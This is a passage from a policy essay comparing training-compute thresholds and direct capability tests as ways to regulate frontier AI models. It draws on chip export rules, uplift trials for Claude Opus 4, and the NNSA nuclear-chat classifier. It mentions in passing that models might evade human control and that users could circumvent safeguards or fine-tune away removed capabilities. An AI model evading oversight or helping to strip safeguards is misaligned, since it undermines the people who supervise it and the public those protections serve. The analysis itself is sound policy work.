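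A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, 2026). A commenter warned BIS about this after the 2022 rule, and BIS shared the concern but did not act on it then. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). It took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

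A licence requirement for data centres in Malaysia or Brazil may not affect buyers like Northwestern Polytechnical. The university rented its H200s and A100s from Chinese companies, and the records give little information about where the chips came from. If the servers were in China, the requirement would not have prevented the rentals.

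## AI training thresholds and the capabilities they stand for

Chip controls restrict what a developer can buy. Since 2023, governments have also written rules for the AI models that developers make with the chips. Most of these rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Lawmakers use this total as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon.

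### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas MTOPS and petaflops measure operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. A language model consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. With N parameters and D tokens, the training compute is therefore roughly

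C = 6 × N × D.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25, operations. A single A100 would need nearly 3,900 years to perform them.

Setting the threshold on total training compute removes one difficulty of the 1990s, when the computer speed needed to design a submarine depended on how long the navy would wait. A developer who trains on half as many chips for twice as long uses the same training compute.

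It is less clear which operations count. Heim and Koessler would include only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They argued in 2024 that later stages usually added around 1 percent to the total, though they could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. The EU and California count the later stages too. The choice matters more now because companies put far more computing into reinforcement learning. In July 2025 the AI company xAI presented its Grok 4 model as having used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so counting only pre-training would roughly halve its total. Heim and Koessler thought such details were not critical while the compute used for the largest models was growing fourfold each year, which means doubling every six months.

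### What the numbers were said to represent

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

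President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share their safety test results. The order described the models of concern by abilities such as making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. But it gave no reason for thinking that these abilities appear at 10^26 operations. The figure applied only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, then the leading model, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold was about five times higher than the computing used for any known model. The department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order.

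The European Union set its threshold lower, at 10^25 operations. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model above this level has "high-impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The European Commission said in December 2023 that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. The threshold therefore identified models that needed closer inspection, without establishing that they were dangerous. A company can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

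California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 that also had a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a training cost of $100 million. He objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but required less of developers, mainly that they publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The state collects this evidence from developers whose models exceed the threshold.

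Bargaining also shaped the California law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill combined 10^26 operations with a cost of over $100 million, and that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model, including its compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report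 Disasters* (2026) quotes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But the law contains no estimate of how much training compute it takes to make a model that could cause this.

### The biological threshold

The 2023 order's other limit, 10^23 operations, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins and DNA. These models can help scientists design new medicines, but officials worried that they could also help someone make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Of the training thresholds, this one most resembled the weapons estimates of the 1990s because it concerned one kind of model and one kind of weapon.

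The order did not explain why the limit for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, and it named no biological task that becomes possible at 10^23 operations. Officials may have based the number on existing models, as their predecessors had based theirs on the Cray-1 in 1988. ESM-2, Meta's leading protein model at the time, had taken about 7 × 10^22 operations to train by outside estimates, slightly below the threshold.

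However, at least one model had already passed the threshold. In *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024), Maug, O'Gara and Besiroglu found that xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model announced in July 2023, exceeded it by a factor of about six. The formula gives the same result for the model's 100 billion parameters and roughly one trillion training tokens.

| Model | Announced | Training compute (operations) |
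|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | About 3 × 10^21 |
| ESM-2 | 2022 | About 7 × 10^22 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | About 6 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | About 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | 2025 | About 2.2 × 10^24 |

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and training it took about 3 percent of the threshold of 10^23 operations. A biological model can therefore be extremely useful well below the threshold, though this doesn't establish whether AlphaFold 2 is dangerous.

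The developers of the two largest models in the table tried to reduce the danger by limiting their training data. EvolutionaryScale, which made ESM3, kept the largest version private and released a much smaller one, trained without data on viruses and certain toxins. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, and reported that the model performed poorly on them. Black and colleagues later found, in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025), that further training could restore some of the missing ability in a smaller version of Evo 2. This takes little compute compared with the original run, so a model's total training compute would hardly reflect the change in risk.

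Models above the 10^23 threshold may still be dangerous, but exceeding it was poor evidence of danger, because a model's training data mattered at least as much as the amount of compute used to train it. The biological limit ended when the order was revoked, and the laws now in force have no equivalent. Evo 2 was trained with less than a quarter of the EU threshold's compute and about a forty-fifth of California's.

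### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". They describe three correlations that connect the two. More compute generally lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly even when loss declines smoothly, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

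They nevertheless defend thresholds as a way to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. Training compute is easy to calculate, a company can estimate it before training, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the company's secrets. Models that use more compute also cost more to train. On an optimistic assumption about the price of renting chips, they estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million and one of 10^25 costs $7 million, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Once a model crosses the threshold, its safeguards should depend on direct tests of its capabilities.

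AI training thresholds have precedents in other legal filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and the EU requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The computer export limits of the 1990s went further, because exceeding one could stop a sale even if nobody had examined what the buyer would do with the computer.

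A threshold can be less exact when it is used as a filter than when it is used as a ban, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some testing and paperwork. But the number cannot be arbitrary. Heim and Koessler's procedure includes identifying the value at which models start to pose the risks in question, and they give 10^26 as an example. They also acknowledge great uncertainty about the risk at any level of compute. Their argument supports measuring training compute more strongly than it supports a threshold of 10^26 or 10^25.

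Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued against the thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted". One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that was outperformed by much smaller models within a year. By the formula, training Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and training the smallest Llama 3 model, which outperformed it, took about 7 × 10^23.

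Hooker preferred thresholds that change as the field advances, for instance by covering a set percentage of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. The National Academies subpanel had suggested much the same for computers in 1991. Such a threshold never becomes obsolete, but it always covers the top models, whether or not they are dangerous.

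Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the role of thresholds in existing law, where they mostly trigger reporting and evaluation. This addresses the complaint that many models above a threshold are harmless, but not the Falcon example, because a threshold also fails as a filter if dangerous models fall below it and nobody has to test them.

### What a sixfold yearly gain does to a fixed number

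How soon dangerous models could fall below a threshold depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves, meaning the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this rate. Comparing old models with new ones is difficult because most tests of AI become too easy within a few years. The paper therefore combines many tests into a single scale, on which each model has a capability and each test a difficulty. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the two. Models that took some of the same tests link the easy tests to the hard ones.

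According to the research group Epoch AI, analysts next combine each model's capability score with its training compute, then separate the improvement due to more compute from the improvement due to better software. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose about sixfold a year.

If a capability requires C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will require C / g^t operations after t years. A capability that first took 10^26 operations will therefore later take far fewer.

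| Years later | Operations needed, g = 6 | Operations needed, g = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

The slower rate comes from older work on image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an influential program for classifying pictures, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, or about 1.7 times less each year.

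At the sixfold rate, a capability exactly at the American threshold in late 2023 would have needed less than 1/200 as much computing by late 2026. The cost would have fallen from Heim and Koessler's $70 million to about $320,000, even if chip prices had not changed. The tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds equals only about 15 months of progress.

The calculation probably overstates the drop for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an invented example, a technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^25 operations but by only 1.1 at 10^20. A gain estimated from the leading models therefore does not fully apply to a run 200 times smaller. However, a small developer can train a model on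 a larger model's answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this technique, distillation, among the ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute.

Heim and Koessler do not think it is obvious whether a threshold should be raised or lowered. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but they also see reasons to raise it, such as finding that models above it pose little risk or that the rules cover too many firms. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26.

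A legislature cannot tell whether to raise or lower a training threshold until it has defined what the threshold represents. Suppose a government set the threshold at 10^26 to mark a particular danger. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the government should lower the threshold to 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. If it instead wanted to cover only the largest models, and their compute grew fourfold a year, it should raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10^27, nearly 14,000 times the lowered threshold. American officials faced a similar choice over MTOPS and kept raising the limit even as better methods reduced the computing power that many weapons applications needed.

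### Leading models below the threshold

Outsiders usually have to guess how much compute a company has used, but on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some of the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities.

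The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figures include reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. A reply notes that the disclosure concerns "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

This is the most direct evidence against a threshold of 10^26. In 2023 no known model had reached that figure, and by 2026 a leading company could advance the frontier without reaching it. If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 requires, those Claude models are not "frontier models" under Californian law, and the law does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases them. Anthropic could still have duties as a company because of a larger model. Firms may also publish such reports when the threshold does not require them to.

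The disclosure also affected a dispute in Washington. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 operations. He argued that it could burden smaller developers and was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27. Most of the year's Claude models are within a factor of ten of 10^25. The cutoff would thus be much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested, although it could still cover many smaller firms.

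Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find and test better algorithms. But the laws count only the operations that go into a model, and a company may run thousands of experiments that aren't included in any model's total. Two companies can therefore release models with the same training compute after using very different amounts of compute for the research behind them.

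OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure in November. Companies would agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is one step closer to capability in Heim and Koessler's chain, and it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response and was interested in shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One difficulty is that pre-training loss, by definition, does not reflect what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, the source of much of its skill at science and programming.

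### Making a model and running it

The computer limits of the 1990s applied to the machine that a weapons designer would use, and each designer needed one for as long as the work went on. A training threshold covers only the making of a model. Once the model exists, anyone who has its parameters can copy and run it with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Llama 3.1 needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or roughly 8 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Its training took as much computing as about 47 billion such answers. Meta let anyone download the parameters, so people could use the finished model without doing any of that training themselves.

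The Commerce Department briefly tried to control this step as well. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the parameters of private models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models that anyone could download, and private models less powerful than the best downloadable model. This set the control at what the Stanford studies call the lower bound of controllability, because withholding a model achieves little when a better one is free. This part of the rule was closer to the reasoning behind the old computer controls than any of the training thresholds were.

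Many models now also give better answers if they use more computing on a question, for instance by trying several solutions and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. However, an older model such as GPT-4 could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computing without much more research. A law could also count the computing used to run a model, but the total would then depend on the user. The same model might be below the threshold when it answers a student and above it when a company runs it for a week on one problem.

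AI regulators have a great advantage over the export officials, who could seldom find out what a foreign laboratory did with a computer. The developer or an outside expert can test what a finished AI model can do before the public gets access. Governments can therefore obtain part of the evidence that GAO could not find in the 1990s, at least for companies within their reach. If tests show that a model above the threshold is harmless, the government can relax its demands.

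The tests can correct a threshold that is too low, but correcting one that is too high requires testing models below it as well. California may come to rely less on the threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, published in November, for baseline standards covering all AI developers and for independent safety testing while companies train, develop and deploy their models.

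## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities directly

A developer can test a finished model on a dangerous task, or on a safer one that resembles it. The result is better evidence of dangerous capability than training compute, but only once someone has decided which ability counts as dangerous and what score would reveal it. AI companies have made these decisions in voluntary safety frameworks since 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

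### The wording of the thresholds

The frameworks focus most on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI each set a first threshold for models that help people with little training. Anthropic defines its threshold in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July. OpenAI defines its own in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which it published on 28 May to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements.

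| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science | Novices with a basic relevant technical background |
| What they do with it | Create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| How much help | The model can "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to succeed |
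| Compared with | Not stated for this threshold; tools of 2023 in its 2025 tests | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |

The same model could meet one definition but not the other. A model that made a novice several times more likely to succeed, but still very unlikely to, might "significantly help" in Anthropic's sense without enabling anyone in OpenAI's. The companies also differ on the scale of harm. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms as severe as the destabilisation of global systems, while OpenAI's framework, like California's law, covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths. A weapon that could kill a hundred people would fall within OpenAI's framework but might not meet Anthropic's threshold.

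Neither company states how much help counts as significant or meaningful. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized OpenAI's earlier wording for not specifying whether a model had to enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The 2026 wording does not specify this either.

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, leaves more for the company to decide. Regulators can insist on a threshold, but the company chooses how to word it. The code treats CBRN as one of four kinds of risk, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI, following the code, describes the CBRN risk as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or significantly increasing the harm they could do. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models,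 wrote a sample framework based on the code, in which the company defines its own risk tiers according to what a model can do.

Both companies have a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic's applies if a well-funded team could make a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 by using a model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only models that replace scarce experts. A model that halved the time such experts needed could be nearly as dangerous without replacing them.

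### The decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, it could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold for stricter ones. The policy therefore required Anthropic to use the stricter safeguards unless it could show that the model was not dangerous.

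The threshold resembled the current one but covered all four kinds of weapon. Anthropic considered biological weapons the most serious danger and ran its own tests only on those, relying on government partners for the rest. In the system card, a technical report published with the model, Anthropic says that most of its tests were designed to rule danger out. A poor score on one is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a good score does not prove that it has the ability.

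The most direct test was a controlled trial with groups of eight to ten people. Each participant had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group's plans an average score of 25 percent and the Claude group's 63 percent, though every plan contained critical failures. Anthropic reports the difference as an "uplift" of 2.53 times.

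Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 was just within the acceptable range. If the internet group had averaged 22.4 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have exceeded 2.8. With groups this small, and a reported margin of 13 percentage points on each average, chance could easily account for such a difference.

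The upper line had a more basic flaw. Since the internet group scored 25 percent, even perfect plans from the Claude group would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative line, but if this means the difference between the two scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. On that reading, no result could have put a model above the upper line, though the trial could still fail to clear one.

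The other tests did not agree with one another.

| Test | Line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% clears the model; above 80% indicates danger | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, as the previous model was |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better on 17 |
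| Four public tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days, with no fixed pass mark. They reported that it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also reports that some outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

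Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the model having reached the threshold. It had already planned to use the stricter safeguards on its next leading model, partly to gain experience with them before they became necessary. These safeguards included programs that block a narrow range of answers about biological weapons, and Anthropic describes more than 100 security measures against theft of the model. The company said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need them. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which had an uplift of 1.70, under ordinary safeguards.

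This was a reasonable decision, because unnecessary safeguards would cost some money and block some legitimate questions, while leaving out necessary ones could contribute to a pandemic. Anthropic based it on all the evidence and on how quickly its models were improving, much as an export official might refuse a sale after looking at the buyer as well as the computer's rating. The main trial's result, 2.53, would have been enough on its own to clear the model.

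### Later decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated the safeguards for that level of capability as a precaution.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. After more tests, it reported in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

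A company can settle a question about cyberattacks by letting the model attack real software in a closed environment. Nobody can responsibly let a novice build a biological weapon to see whether a model helps, so biological tests have to be limited to plans, questions and harmless substitutes. Anthropic still described its later model Claude Opus 5 cautiously, saying it "treats" the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not new ones.

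### Nuclear questions

A model's nuclear weapons capabilities are harder for a company to test because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", and also points to physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. Its detailed CBRN tiers mainly describe biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's thresholds no longer name nuclear weapons.

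Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the American weapons laboratories. NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment for a year. Anthropic does not publish the results, and the agency gives the company only general findings and guidance.

The agency then listed signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy, in a form it could share outside the classified system. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, and announced it on 21 August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). To avoid exposing secrets or users' conversations, the partners tested it on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic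 developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that about three quarters of the prompts were concerning, whereas real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and mostly harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. With no false alarms among 80, the true rate could still be nearly 4 percent, or almost 400 in 10,000 harmless conversations on similar subjects.

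When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the deployed classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic found that a second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified the news conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

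In 1996 the Commerce Department set its computer limits without using what the weapons laboratories knew about foreign nuclear work. Anthropic's classifier uses such knowledge, and the NNSA could contribute without revealing a design. But the list describes suspicious conversations, which are easier to define than dangerous capabilities. A person can ask an alarming question of a model that can't give a useful answer. Only the unpublished tests provide evidence of how much a model could help.

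### Help compared with what

Any measure of how much a model helps someone depends on what that person could have done without it. Anthropic's 2025 tests used the tools available in 2023 as the baseline, and OpenAI uses those available in 2021. Fixing the date keeps the threshold from rising each time someone releases a better model, the way the MTOPS limits rose each time manufacturers produced a faster computer.

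Anthropic's trials show how the choice of comparison affects the measured uplift. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 under Deloitte's updated marking scheme. The uplift of Claude Opus 4 would be about 1.65 if measured against that model instead of the internet. A company that always compared each new model with its previous one could release a series of models with small increases in risk, even if the final model was far more dangerous than anything available in 2023.

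However, using a fixed date leaves out what people can already get elsewhere. If anyone can download an equally helpful model, safeguards on Claude will not stop a determined novice. Anthropic now considers what is available elsewhere as a separate question. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from competitors. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on how little they add, its board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report.

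### From a test score to real harm

A written plan is still far from a weapon. Anthropic calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios" because they leave out materials, practical skill and persistence. Experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, and some told Anthropic that others exaggerate its importance. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate real risk from test results, but admits that it is unsure how the two are related. Ho and Berg (2025) examined this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.

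These tests can underestimate or overestimate the danger. Participants had two days, whereas a real attacker might have a year and learn to use the model better, so OpenAI treats the ability it finds in a single round of testing as a minimum. But an attacker with an excellent plan might still fail at the first practical step.

A controlled trial is better evidence than the engineers' guesses in the 1995 Stanford study because it measures what people achieve with and without the technology. Nobody did this for military computing. Such trials were also rare at AI companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found one at Anthropic and none at the other six companies it reviewed.

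The dangerous capabilities are also better defined than the military needs that GAO looked for and did not find, since the companies name a type of user, a type of weapon and sometimes a date for comparison. But "significantly help", their standard for how much help matters, leaves as much to judgement as the State Department's estimate that weapons work on slower computers "may take slightly longer".

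### Tests that models outgrow

Some tests stop being informative within a year or two. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on the virology questions with images, so Anthropic considered that test no longer informative. Anthropic also used a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, on which its designers expected experts to score about 10 percent. Claude Opus 4 scored 45 percent, but Anthropic did not know what score would indicate danger. On some computing tasks, models did well by finding published answers instead of working them out.

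Defenders of direct testing reply that a company can replace a bad test when it learns more, whereas a number in a law stays until legislators change it. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, arguing that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It instead required a case, based on all the evidence, that a model was far enough from the threshold. In 2026 it wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which tests would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

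The reply is a good one about the tests, but the company can also revise the thresholds and the safeguards while its own products are approaching those thresholds. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. One version, which took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main biological danger came from many users getting around the safeguards, not from theft by a few employees. This is plausible, but a company that needed an easier standard could have given the same explanation.

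*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, too, was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the Critical level.

Outside reviewers could judge whether a revision was based on evidence or made for convenience. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report omits important information and covers a model able to automate AI research, though the oversight trust can request one at any time. Crossing a chemical or biological threshold does not trigger a review. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that ruling out that a model had crossed the AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

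### Compute as the trigger for a test

Good tests take weeks of expert work, which is one reason to use training compute only to decide which models to test, as Heim and Koessler proposed. OpenAI's two frameworks come close to this approach. Legal compute thresholds help determine which models its governance framework covers, and tests determine the safeguards. Its Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal thresholds.

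Anthropic once used its own compute trigger, which from October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. Because the company measures growth from the last model it tested, the trigger does not become obsolete as a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations can. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, and a developer reaches the trigger about every five months. But outsiders cannot easily check the growth in effective compute, since it depends on the company's own estimate of how much its algorithms have improved.

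The 2026 policy has no such trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The company must test a model to know whether the model meets that standard, and cheap automated tests are enough if it is willing to run them. A legal trigger matters more for developers that would rather not test their models. But a trigger set at 10^26 operations can miss a frontier model, as Anthropic's 2026 models show.
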